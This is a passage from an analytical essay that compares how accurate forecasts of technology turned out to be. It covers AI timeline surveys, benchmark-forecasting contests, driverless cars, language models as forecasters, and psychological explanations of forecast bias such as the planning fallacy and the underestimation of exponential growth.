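All three revisions for machine intelligence made the date earlier, by 2, 12 and 5 years. If the 2024 respondents are right, the 2016 forecast was 19 years too late (45 years instead of 26), which gives a correction factor of about 0.6. Forecasts from the 1960s erred in the opposite direction, with dates that were too early.

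If each revision were equally likely to go either way, three would all go in the same direction one time in four. These three are slightly stronger evidence than that because they all moved earlier, while forecasts for a technology that hasn't arrived should tend to move later. But most of the change came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared, so the three revisions may reflect one surprise that researchers took several years to take fully into account. Forecasts for full automation moved 26 years later between the first two surveys and then earlier twice, so they don't show the same pattern.

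The groups of respondents also changed. AI Impacts drew them from two conferences in 2016 and 2022, and from six conferences and journals in the later surveys. For the 2024 survey, it wrote to 19,874 addresses and got a response rate of about 10%, compared with 21% in 2016. According to Portfolio, the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less. The results came out in September 2026, more than 18 months after the responses were collected, so even the latest forecasts don't reflect recent developments.

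An older survey makes the trend look less steady. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported that the median expert gave machine intelligence an even chance by about 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. They collected those answers in 2012 and 2013, from different groups and with a different definition. The 2024 forecast of 2042 is therefore close to what some experts expected more than a decade earlier.

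Alexander argues that readers shouldn't correct any of these forecasts for bias. He writes that people who expect AI late assume experts fall for hype, and people who expect it soon assume experts underrate change, but that the forecasters have already tried to allow for both. In 2023 he accepted a range of 10 to 40 years. His warning about one-sided corrections is sound, but his own evidence weakens the claim that respondents had thought carefully, since many overlooked things AI could already do. In *My AI Opinions*, a later post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he gave a 50% chance that AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034.

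### Metaculus moves both ways

Forecasters on Metaculus can change their answers at any time, so their revisions show how opinion shifts in more detail than surveys held years apart. In the site's question on "weakly general AI", they forecast when a single system will be able to perform a set of tasks, including passing the SAT (an American university entrance exam), interpreting ambiguous sentences, playing a video game and passing a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human.

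The median date began at 2055 and fell to 2033 after OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020. It then rose by about 15 years, according to Alexander, for no obvious reason. It fell sharply again in April 2022, after Google published a paper on PaLM, a larger model. ChatGPT and GPT-4 hardly changed it. One experienced forecaster complained that the community had been "wildly out of line with progress" before the 2022 drop.

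The Metaculus date also moved later between 2025 and 2026, and stood at August 2028 in late July 2026. No updated survey of AI researchers covers the same period, so the Metaculus forecasters and the researchers don't necessarily disagree about recent progress. Part of the Metaculus delay may come from the question itself, because a capable system still has to pass the specified tests.

These reversals look more like scatter than a steady error in one direction. In June 2023 Alexander noted that if the estimate at the time was right, the one from three years earlier had been about 25 years too late. But someone who had corrected for that error by shifting subsequent forecasts to earlier dates would have made the 2025 forecast worse, judged by the 2026 one. Both comparisons judge a forecast by a later forecast, not by an actual outcome.

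### Driverless cars

Forecasts about driverless cars can be checked against outcomes, and they show what can happen between a demonstration and a service people can use. These four forecasts come from companies or their leaders.

| Forecast | Date forecast | What happened | Timing error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, 2012: ordinary people can use driverless cars within five years | 2017 | Waymo, Google's former car project, opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in October 2020 | About +3 years |
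| Ford, 2016: cars without steering wheels carry ride-hailing passengers | 2021 | Ford's partner Argo AI closed in October 2022 with no such service | At least +1 year when Argo closed |
| General Motors, 2017: robotaxis operate at scale in large cities | 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022, on a small scale | At least +3 years |
| Elon Musk of Tesla, 2019: more than a million robotaxis are on the road | 2020 | Tesla began a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car | At least +5 years |

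All four forecasts were too early. Brin predicted five years and the public waited eight, which gives a correction factor of about 1.6. A generous scorer could call his forecast correct because Waymo gave some members of the public rides in 2017, though with a safety driver at the wheel. The other three have larger factors or are not yet fully resolved, because a small pilot service does not count as deployment at scale.

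These examples are well known because the companies missed their targets, and the companies had reasons to announce early dates to investors and competitors, so the examples can't show how wrong AI researchers usually are about deployment. They do suggest that a good forecast of when AI can perform a task may be a poor forecast of when customers can buy it. A company also has to handle rare situations safely, satisfy regulators and keep operating costs manageable, and the 2016 survey's definition of "feasible" included none of these requirements.

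Alexander makes the same distinction in his later forecast. He gives a 50% chance that less than ten years will pass between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them, and a 25% chance that the gap will be less than three years. If the gap is ten years, someone who used an accurate forecast of the first date to plan for the second would be a decade too early.

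## Forecasts of AI progress since 2021

Since 2021, many forecasters have predicted how AI systems would score on particular benchmarks one to three years later, and a good number of those dates have now passed. Checking these forecasts takes less subjective judgment than deciding whether AI has reached a milestone like composing a convincing song. It also shows the direction of the error, because forecasters expected a score too late if AI exceeded it by the forecast date, and too early if AI fell short of it.

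### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, set up a contest to forecast the best score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June in each year from 2022 to 2025. Contestants used Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. Each benchmark had $5,000 in prizes.

Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, reported that progress had been much faster than forecast on two of the four benchmarks. On MATH, a set of problems from mathematics competitions, the best score was 6.9% when the contest began. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but a Google model called Minerva scored 50.3%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level, they expected 57.1% and the best model scored about 68%. The forecasters had assigned very low probabilities to scores that high on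 either benchmark.

The forecasters had expected a MATH score just over 50% by June 2025, which Steinhardt had found surprisingly high. Minerva almost reached that score three years early. Progress that the forecasters had expected to take nearly four years took less than one, which gives a correction factor of about 0.2. But Minerva's score came out on the day the forecasts resolved, so the error for 2022 would have been much smaller if the contest had closed a day earlier.

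Hypermind also limited how wide a range people could enter. Eli Lifland, a well-regarded forecaster who took part, thought this might have mattered for MMLU, but he was 90% sure that Minerva's MATH score would have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid a forecasting group called Samotsvety, which faced no such limit, to predict the MATH score for 2026. Minerva's score was already around the 75th percentile of that forecast.

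Progress on the other two benchmarks was closer to the forecasts. AI improved somewhat faster than expected at recognising actions in videos, and somewhat more slowly at classifying images altered to fool it.

In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023. He was slightly too high on MATH, where the new record of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and slightly too low on MMLU, where the record fell at the 66th (Steinhardt 2023, *AI forecasting two years in*). Metaculus forecasters did about as well. Hypermind forecasters were close on MATH but again far too low on MMLU.

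Some forecasters had apparently corrected their error after one surprise. Shortening all the new forecasts by the previous year's factor of 0.2 would have made the good ones much worse. Steinhardt notes, however, that two benchmarks are a very small sample.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 people for a tournament on threats to humanity. Some were experts in fields such as AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Others were superforecasters, people with a record of high accuracy in earlier tournaments, usually on questions that resolved within about a year. They exchanged arguments for four months, but neither group changed the other's views much, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*.

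By mid-2025 the organisers could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The table shows the probability each group had given to the AI results that occurred, using figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. For the three benchmarks, the probability is presumably that of a score at least as high as the actual one.

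| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected AI progress to come later than it did, and the superforecasters were further off on all four questions. The median superforecaster expected an AI to win gold at the Olympiad in 2035 and the median expert in 2030, so their timing errors were about −10 and −5 years. The correction factors, counted from the end of the tournament, are about 0.2 and 0.35.

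The Olympiad result probably overstates how late the forecasts were in general, because the tournament also included questions about goals that AI had not reached by 2025. The benchmark questions don't have this problem, because forecasters predicted the score at a fixed date.

The tournament's forecasters made the opposite error on climate technology, where they overestimated progress. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters also expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

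The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters on all six of these questions, so they were more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. Across all resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public.

Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not beat the trend rule either. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The rules' success on such questions doesn't mean that a trend line would have predicted the Olympiad result.

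### Why four AI questions are few

If the four AI results had been independent, the probability of all four occurring would have been 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023, or about 1 in 32,000, using the superforecasters' figures, and about 1 in 500 using the experts' figures. Calibrated forecasters would almost never see independent results that unlikely.

But the results were not independent. MATH and the Olympiad both test competition mathematics, and a better language model usually improves on all three benchmarks at once. If a single development, such as a better way of training language models, decided all four results, and Olympiad gold never came without the three high scores, the chance of all four would equal the chance of the least likely one. That was 2.3% for the superforecasters (1 in 43) and 8.6% for the experts (1 in 12). The true figures must lie between this extreme and full independence.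 The superforecasters' forecasts look poor in either case, but the experts could have been reasonably well calibrated and unlucky.

The tournament also overlaps with Steinhardt's contest, since both used the MATH and MMLU benchmarks and both preceded ChatGPT. The tournament's forecasters made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. Treating the two as separate evidence would count much of the same surprise twice.

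Some of the superforecasters' error was also about what AI could already do. In the first stage of the tournament, they gave only a 5% chance that the MATH score would exceed 55% in 2024, although Minerva had reached 50.3% around the time they answered. They raised their forecast in the final stage. Steinhardt suggests they may have run short of time at first, but he still sees the early forecast as a sign of poor intuitions about AI.

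### The AI Digest survey for 2025

People who follow AI closely made better benchmark forecasts for 2025. The website AI Digest recruited 421 of them, mainly through X and its own newsletter, to predict where AI would stand at the end of that year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

About 73% of these forecasters claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, but four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half of all the forecasters expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, whereas the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 put that point at 2047. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. If people who expect powerful AI soon generally expect progress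 too early, these forecasters should have overestimated the scores.

The table gives their median forecasts. Some people answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model and others after, so the starting scores include o3. The last column divides the actual improvement by the forecast improvement, so a figure above 100% means the forecast was too late.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Actual gain as a share of forecast gain |
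|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 56% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 104% |

On average, AI improved about 15% more than the forecasters expected, but two of the forecasts were nearly exact and one was clearly too early. Some participants also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Averaged over the five benchmarks, 81% of these ranges contained it, which is almost perfect calibration.

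The combined FrontierMath forecast looks better than it was because two opposite errors partly cancelled out. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast before o3's announcement was around 30% below the final result, and the median afterwards was around 10% too high because people gave too much weight to one impressive announcement.

The forecasters may have overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified because the benchmark has faulty tests. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59% had tests that reject correct solutions. Those problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, which would make a score of 88% very hard to reach by solving the problems correctly. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in the middle of the year, so its result is not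 strictly comparable with its starting score.

### Do benchmark scores measure usefulness?

The survey's forecasters were much less accurate about revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. Only 58% of their 80% ranges contained that figure.

Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure. The survey gave current revenue as $4.7 billion, using an August 2024 figure for OpenAI, but by December the total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the survey's figure. The same multiple of the December total would have been about $22 billion, so the outdated figure explains roughly 40% of the error, and faster growth than forecast explains the rest.

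If customers buy AI because it is useful, these forecasters expected useful AI to arrive later than it did, even though they were among the people most confident of rapid progress. But revenue is an imperfect measure of usefulness. A company may buy AI tools before it knows whether they save money, and may keep buying them because competitors do.

An AI system that matches human experts on RE-Bench may still be unable to do their work, because RE-Bench tasks have clear goals and give quick feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many jobs going on at once. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only at the slower pace expected by people with long timelines. Epoch AI thinks the survey largely supports him, apart from the revenue figures.

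This also explains how people can agree on next year's benchmark scores and disagree by decades about human-level AI. Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, has argued for timelines of several decades, whereas Lifland's median was around 2031 when the two compared views. A major disagreement between them is over how well progress on benchmarks indicates progress towards AI that can do people's jobs, which even perfect benchmark forecasts wouldn't settle.

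The survey's other questions about effects outside the laboratory were no easier to forecast. Participants expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. They also estimated the chances that OpenAI would raise its official ratings of the dangers from its models. The three ratings that could be scored all rose, after forecasts of 60%, 65% and 30%. The 30% forecast was for help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Many participants had doubted that a model could give much help to people with only basic training.

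### The expert panel and *AI 2027*

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year panel in which AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public answer repeated surveys, creating a more systematic record of forecasts. In one survey, the median expert forecast that the best AI system would score 14% on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030.

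OpenAI's GPT-5.2 exceeded the panel's forecast for 2026 after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. But this result covers only one benchmark, and nobody could have known before the end of 2026 that a forecast was too high.

The panel has also forecast how far the 80% time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, will rise by the end of 2026. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes 80% of the time. These forecasts come from the survey wave covered by the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, in which the median expert put human-level AI at 2050. As of October 2026, it is too early to score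 them.

The clearest recent example of a forecast that was too early is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a group that expects very fast progress. In its scenario, AI takes over AI research and then improves very rapidly. When the group later graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, it found that progress had been slower than predicted.

One problem was their estimate of how much AI tools were already speeding up research. They had published the scenario before a METR study found that such tools slowed programmers down. They now think the speed-up in late 2025 was about what they had estimated for early 2025. They were therefore most of a year too early on this measure, largely because they had misjudged the speed-up at the time of publication. They argue that this makes the grading somewhat harsh, since AI tools did improve during the year.

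*AI 2027* was also a single scenario, not a set of median forecasts. Lifland, who co-wrote it, had a median for human-level AI several years after 2027.

### Language models as forecasters

Language models now make forecasts, and their progress has tested predictions of how soon AI would match the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* cites a podcast in which the statistician Nate Silver expected this to take 10–15 years and the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two.

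Cowen's estimate looks much better so far. In July 2026 the institute found that AI systems had matched superforecasters on its benchmark, ForecastBench, and in September an AI won Metaculus's seasonal cup for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AI systems took second and fifth place.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the July result because ForecastBench compares current AI systems with answers that superforecasters gave in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable. Human professionals were also still ahead in spring 2026, when ten of them beat the leading bots on 99 questions in Metaculus's comparison (*FutureEval spring results*).

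Long-range timelines differ from the questions in these contests, which mostly resolve within months. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* accepts that AI matches top humans on ordinary questions, but says researchers still need to find out how well it does on other kinds. About a year earlier, AI systems had done significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock-market crash.

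One study suggests that language models have a strong tendency to predict scientific advances too late. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked six models to predict when particular advances would become public. All six gave dates that were too late on average, by 5 to 36 months depending on the model.

However, the researchers wrote the date questions from advances published between January 2024 and March 2026, so every question was about something that had already happened, and any answer after March 2026 was bound to be too late. One question asked when scientists would find two compounds that strengthened morphine's pain relief in mice in a particular way without adding certain side effects of another opioid. GPT-5.4 answered November 2029, and the correct answer was December 2025. A date years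 away may have been sensible for such a specific result, since many equally specific ideas take longer or never work. The study has no date questions about those ideas, so it can't show that the models would be too late on a fair sample.

Selection doesn't fully explain the largest errors. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 were tested on the same selection of advances, and their training data ended within two months of each other. But GPT-4o's predicted dates were 36 months too late on average, while Llama 3.3's were only 5 months too late. Much of that difference must therefore come from the models.

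Wu and colleagues also included altered versions of advances in a set of yes-or-no questions about what would happen by a certain date. The models got 45–53% of these right, while always answering "no" would have scored 57%. This is better evidence that the models forecast science poorly, but it doesn't show whether their dates are generally too early or too late.

### What one to three years can say about decades

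The best forecasters can predict events further ahead than others can, but not decades further. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in the Hindustan Times, found that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't about as well 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. This advantage is impressive, but it tells us little about how accurate a forecast for 2050 would be.

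The correlations between forecasters' accuracy on the tournament's resolved questions and their views of the long-run risks were all close to zero. Similarly, in the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast benchmarks about as well as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.39).

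These comparisons are weak evidence that short-run skill is useless over longer periods. The tournament scored only 38 questions, few of them about AI, and its participants differed little in accuracy, so a modest relationship would have been hard to detect. But they do mean that nobody can yet use a good short-range record to decide whose long-range forecast to trust. Sarma and colleagues call extending these methods to long horizons an open problem. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* goes further, arguing that probability estimates of extinction rest on no validated model or method, though it supports quantitative forecasting in general.

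Even a real short-range error may not grow with the forecast's horizon. Suppose two people each expect an AI result in two years, and it arrives in one. The first didn't know about the last year of progress but judged the pace correctly, so her forty-year forecast should also be about one year too late. The second knew where AI stood but thought progress was half as fast as it was, so his forty-year forecast could be twenty years too late. Their two-year forecasts are identical, but halving their forty-year forecasts would help only the second person.

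Several of the errors since 2021 came at least partly from misjudging what was already true when the forecast was made. Superforecasters did not at first allow for Minerva, the AI Digest survey gave an old revenue figure, and *AI 2027* misjudged how much AI was already helping researchers. Many respondents to the 2022 survey of AI researchers predicted that AI would later do things it could already do. Correction factors calculated from such errors would move long-range dates much too far.

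However, errors about pace can shift a timeline by decades. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model estimates when someone will be able to afford enough computing to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy profoundly. In 2020 her median estimate was 2050, and in 2022 it was 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that the same model gives a date of about 2090 when it uses the tournament superforecasters' median estimates. Most of the gap came from different expectations of how quickly computing would get cheaper and how quickly spending on it would grow.

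By 2023, someone had already spent more on a training run than the superforecasters had estimated for the most expensive run by 2024. Actual spending was still far below Cotra's forecast for 2025, so the early evidence did not fully support either side.

Better estimates of computing might not have changed the superforecasters' minds about transformative AI. Using their own estimates, Cotra's model gave about a 35% chance that there would be enough computing for it by 2070. But when the organisers asked directly about transformative AI by that year, the median superforecaster gave it a 3.75% chance. The superforecasters evidently had other reasons for expecting it late, and checking their forecasts of computing costs can't show whether those reasons were right.

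The next group of tournament questions resolves in 2030, eight years after forecasters answered them. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that human-level AI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

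## What the cases share and where they differ

Forecasters in the 2022 tournament expected AI to improve more slowly than it did and hydrogen to be cheaper than it turned out to be. General optimism about technology cannot explain both errors, because it would have pushed both forecasts the same way. The direction of error also varies among the other fields. The table shows the clearest scored results from each field.

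| Forecasters | Event | Horizon | Direction | Towards what they wanted? | Size | Unresolved when scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospice doctors, 1996 | Patient's death | Days to months | Too late | Yes | Cancer patients: median of 75 days predicted, 26 lived | About 4% |
| Trial investigators | Own trial closes on time | Length of the trial | Too early | Yes | 72% forecast, 13% happened | None, but nobody measured the delays |
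| Vaccine specialists, 2020 | COVID-19 vaccine for the public | 15 months | Too late | No | Took 10–11 months | None |
| Fusion planners and builders | Seven milestones | Mostly 10–35 years | Too early | Yes | 1976 plan: 22 years forecast, at least 50 needed | 6 of 7 |
| Kahn and Wiener, 1967 | 100 innovations | 33 years | Too early | Probably | Over 83% expected, about 45% judged to have arrived | About 55% |
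| Solar specialists, 2007 | Competitive price | 23–43 years | Too late | No | Took about 12 years | None |
| Wind experts, 2015 | Onshore cost forecast for 2050 | 35 years | Too late | No | Reached, or nearly, by 2019 | None, on one measure |
| AI pioneers, 1958–67 | Four milestones | 10–30 years | Too early | Yes | Chess: 10 years forecast, 39 needed | 1 of 4, and 1 disputed |
| AI researchers, 2016 | 32 milestones | Mostly up to 10 years | Balanced | – | By early 2023, nine expected and ten reached | 22 of 32 |
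| Carmakers and Google, 2012–19 | Driverless services | 1–5 years | Too early | Yes | Google: five years forecast, eight needed | Up to 3 of 4 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Four AI results | 2–3 years | Too late | Unclear | Gave an average of 9.7% to results that occurred | Other AI questions still open |

The forecasts are too early in five rows, too late in five, and balanced in one. The sizes of the errors look more lopsided than the counts. A forecast that is too late can't miss by more than the number of years it looked ahead, unless the forecaster overlooked something that already existed, while one that is too early can miss by any amount. The solar specialists could have been at most 43 years too late, but the 1976 fusion plan is already 28 years past its date and its error can keep growing. Averaging errors in years therefore makes experts look too early even if just as many are too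 late.

### Wishes and plans

Wishful thinking fits six of the nine errors where we can reasonably guess what the forecasters wanted. Doctors want their patients to live, and fusion planners, trial investigators, carmakers and AI pioneers wanted their own work to succeed soon. But if each case were a coin flip, at least six of the nine would fit about one time in four. The other three errors went against the forecasters' likely wishes. Vaccine specialists had strong reason to want a vaccine in 2020, as solar and wind experts did to want cheap solar and wind power. Wishes may still have affected their forecasts, but something else must have outweighed them.

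Forecasts can err in the direction people hope for without hope causing the error. Roy (2014), in *Belief in optimism might be more problematic than actual optimism*, argues that people often underestimate how long a task will take because they misremember how long similar tasks took. In his research, features of the task, such as its length, affected estimates more than whether the person was doing the task or watching. Correcting people's memories also made their predictions more accurate. Roy accepts that motives sometimes matter, and his article is an opinion piece based largely on his own studies. He also reports that people estimate durations well when they get frequent feedback, but the Chicago doctors got frequent feedback and did not become accurate.

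The planning fallacy is a narrower explanation. Kahneman and Tversky (1979) used the term for the belief that one's own project will go to plan, even though one knows that most similar projects ran late. For *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross phoned 37 psychology students who were close to finishing a thesis and asked when they would hand it in. The students predicted 33.9 days on average, and the 33 who finished took 55.5. The averages leave out four others who had still not finished two semesters later, so the true error was larger. Only 30% of the students met their own date, and fewer than half met even the date they gave for the case where everything went as badly as possible.

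In another experiment, students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. About 71% of their thoughts were plans for getting it done, 7% were about past assignments, and 3% were about things that might go wrong. *Backward planning*, a later paper, lists evidence of the same underestimation in personal, academic and work-related tasks.

People who predict someone else's progress can err the other way. In a study by Buehler and his colleagues, a control group of students expected to finish a computer assignment in 5.5 days and took 6.8. Other students, who read about them and their deadlines, predicted they would take 8.5 days. This resembles the contrast between the investigators, who forecast their own trials, and the vaccine specialists, most of whom presumably forecast other people's work.

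The resemblance is limited. The observers knew that each assignment was due in one or two weeks, which may have pulled their guesses later, whereas technologies have no due date. Kahn and Wiener were too early about other people's inventions, while the solar specialists were too late about their own industry. The planning fallacy fits the trials, the fusion machines and the driverless cars well, but it explains little about the doctors' predictions, since a patient's death isn't a project that the doctor is planning.

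In the same set of experiments, one group of students described how their past assignments had gone and then worked out what this implied for the new one. With early and late misses cancelling out, their predictions were off by an average of 0.1 days, compared with 1.3 days for the control group. But the typical miss, ignoring its direction, was about the same in both groups (1.9 days against 1.8). The exercise had made some students too pessimistic without making the rest more accurate.

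### Dates that win support

A forecaster may also give a date without believing it. People who study large projects use the term "strategic misrepresentation" for distorting a forecast on purpose to win approval or money. Bent Flyvbjerg, a leading researcher on the subject, compared the predicted and actual costs of a large sample of projects, according to the Project Management Institute's *Planning for the planning fallacy*. But a cost overrun looks the same whether the planner lied or was honestly mistaken, so telling the two apart requires evidence of what the planner privately believed.

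Buehler and colleagues tried to test, on a small scale, whether people give early dates to make a good impression. They asked 104 students to predict when they would finish two tasks, and told some of them that the researchers would check the predictions. If the students had been trying to impress, those who expected a check should have been more careful, but they were just as optimistic as the others. For academic tasks, the students predicted 5.8 days and took 10.7. They said they were 74% sure of meeting their dates, but 37% did. So people can give dates that are far too early without intending to mislead, although these students had no funding to gain from an early date.

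Only the hospice study in the table measured both private and stated estimates. Doctors would have given some patients longer estimates than they privately held, but most of the error was already in the private estimates. ITER also kept its official 2025 start date long after it had become unachievable. For the carmakers and the fusion companies, we know only that early dates could help them raise money. The wind survey is some evidence against incentives as the explanation, since experts at companies were as accurate as those at universities.

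In large institutions, honest and deliberate errors can reinforce each other. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (Lin, 2026) describes how this happens when the US military buys weapons. A programme usually begins because an early result looked good, so the first evidence is favourable. Its manager must compete with other programmes for money and has little reason to be candid about problems. Military culture also prizes a "can-do" attitude, which makes objections easy to dismiss. For example, a review of the Army's Future Combat System, which cost at least $19 billion before it was cancelled, found that managers felt they had to stay positive and not dwell on problems. Working in a team may add to the optimism. *Is your time always running out?* (Jarrett, 2005) reports that groups of students were even more optimistic about completion times than individuals were.

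Several of Lin's examples are forecasts that failed badly. In 1966 the Secretary of the Army told Congress that engineers had solved all the major problems of a missile defence system. The US opened one missile defence site in 1975 and closed it within months because of its cost and doubts that it would work. The Navy spent about $500 million over fifteen years on an electromagnetic gun and cancelled it in 2021, partly because the barrels wore out too quickly. These examples can't show how often military forecasts are too early, because Lin chose them to illustrate excessive optimism. He also gives GPS as a counterexample. Government auditors criticised the programme in 1977 because its users had not formally established a need for it, but nearly all US military vehicles and weapons now rely on it.

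Competition for money could make funded programmes late even if every forecaster were honest and unbiased. Suppose ten teams each estimate when their weapon will be ready, and their estimates are as likely to be too early as too late. If the military funds the three teams with the earliest dates, it will tend to pick teams whose estimates were too early. The same would apply to investors choosing among fusion companies. It would not apply to the vaccine specialists or the tournament's forecasters, because nobody chose projects based on their answers.

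### Missed trends and missed routes

The explanations so far mostly predict that forecasts will be too early. Two others predict that they will be too late. One is that people underestimate exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every period. Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) showed psychology students a pollution index that read 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 over five successive years, and asked them to predict its value five years later. If the index keeps growing at the same rate, the answer is about 22,000. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* reports that the answers in the 1975 study fit a pattern in which people continued the series at a constant rate but typically used less than a fifth of the true exponent. Someone who used exactly a fifth would answer about 400.

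A person who uses a fifth of the exponent expects growth to any given level to take five times as long as it does. Later experiments found errors in the same direction. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend trends on scatterplots. They extended straight lines with almost no bias but consistently underestimated exponential growth when the data were noisy. Schonger and Sele (2021) list studies that found this underestimation in judgments about subjects such as plant growth, economic growth and personal finance.

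People tend to underestimate exponential growth, but *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* found that they make a much smaller error when a series is falling. The bias could therefore explain why energy agencies underestimated the growth in solar installations better than it explains the 2007 forecasts of solar's falling price. It also fits the superforecasters, who expected spending on AI computing to grow more slowly than it did. It doesn't explain the onshore wind forecast, which matched the past rate of improvement before that rate changed. Nor does it explain the vaccine specialists' forecasts, because they had no exponential trend to underestimate.

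The other explanation is that forecasters imagine a single route to a result and judge the result unlikely because that route looks hard. The essay *Technology Forecasting* argues that a technology fails only if every possible way of making it work fails. If there are five independent routes, each with a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The essay gives the example of the Manhattan Project, which pursued several methods at once because nobody knew which would work.

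COVID-19 vaccines fit this explanation best. The specialists gave the first large trial a 60% chance of success, and three vaccines were already in the last stage of testing. If each had an independent 60% chance, there would be a 94% chance that at least one would succeed. The chances weren't independent, because most developers aimed at the same part of the virus. The specialists may also have allowed for several candidates when they gave their dates.

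Having many routes to a goal hasn't prevented delays in other fields. Fusion researchers have tried magnets, lasers and many machines, and HIV researchers have tried many vaccine designs. The essay suggests that carmakers could choose among many kinds of sensor to make driverless cars safe, yet all four forecasts of driverless services were too early. The essay acknowledges that some problems have one unavoidable step, and finding materials for a fusion reactor may be such a step. But forecasters need to know beforehand which problems these are. The essay offers arguments and examples but no scored forecasts.

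### Software, hardware and customers

Information technology met its forecast deadlines more often than physical technology in both Kahn and Wiener's list and the Army collection. Lin says defence start-ups make a similar distinction between weapons, which are limited by physics and manufacturing, and software that coordinates existing equipment, which can change quickly. He warns that most real systems need both. For example, the US military tested an experimental program that looked for missiles in images taken from a different angle from those in its training data. It was right about 25% of the time and reported 90% confidence in its wrong answers.

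The cases in the table don't follow this division. Forecasts for solar panels, wind turbines and vaccines, which are all physical, were too late, while the AI pioneers' forecasts for software were decades too early. Rapid progress in computing also didn't necessarily surprise people. In the comments on Andrew Gelman's blog (2018), Mark Palko points out that people had expected exponential growth in computing since Moore's law in 1965, and doubts that the results exceeded expectations by much. The contrast between mass-produced goods and large one-off projects seems to fit the energy cases better.

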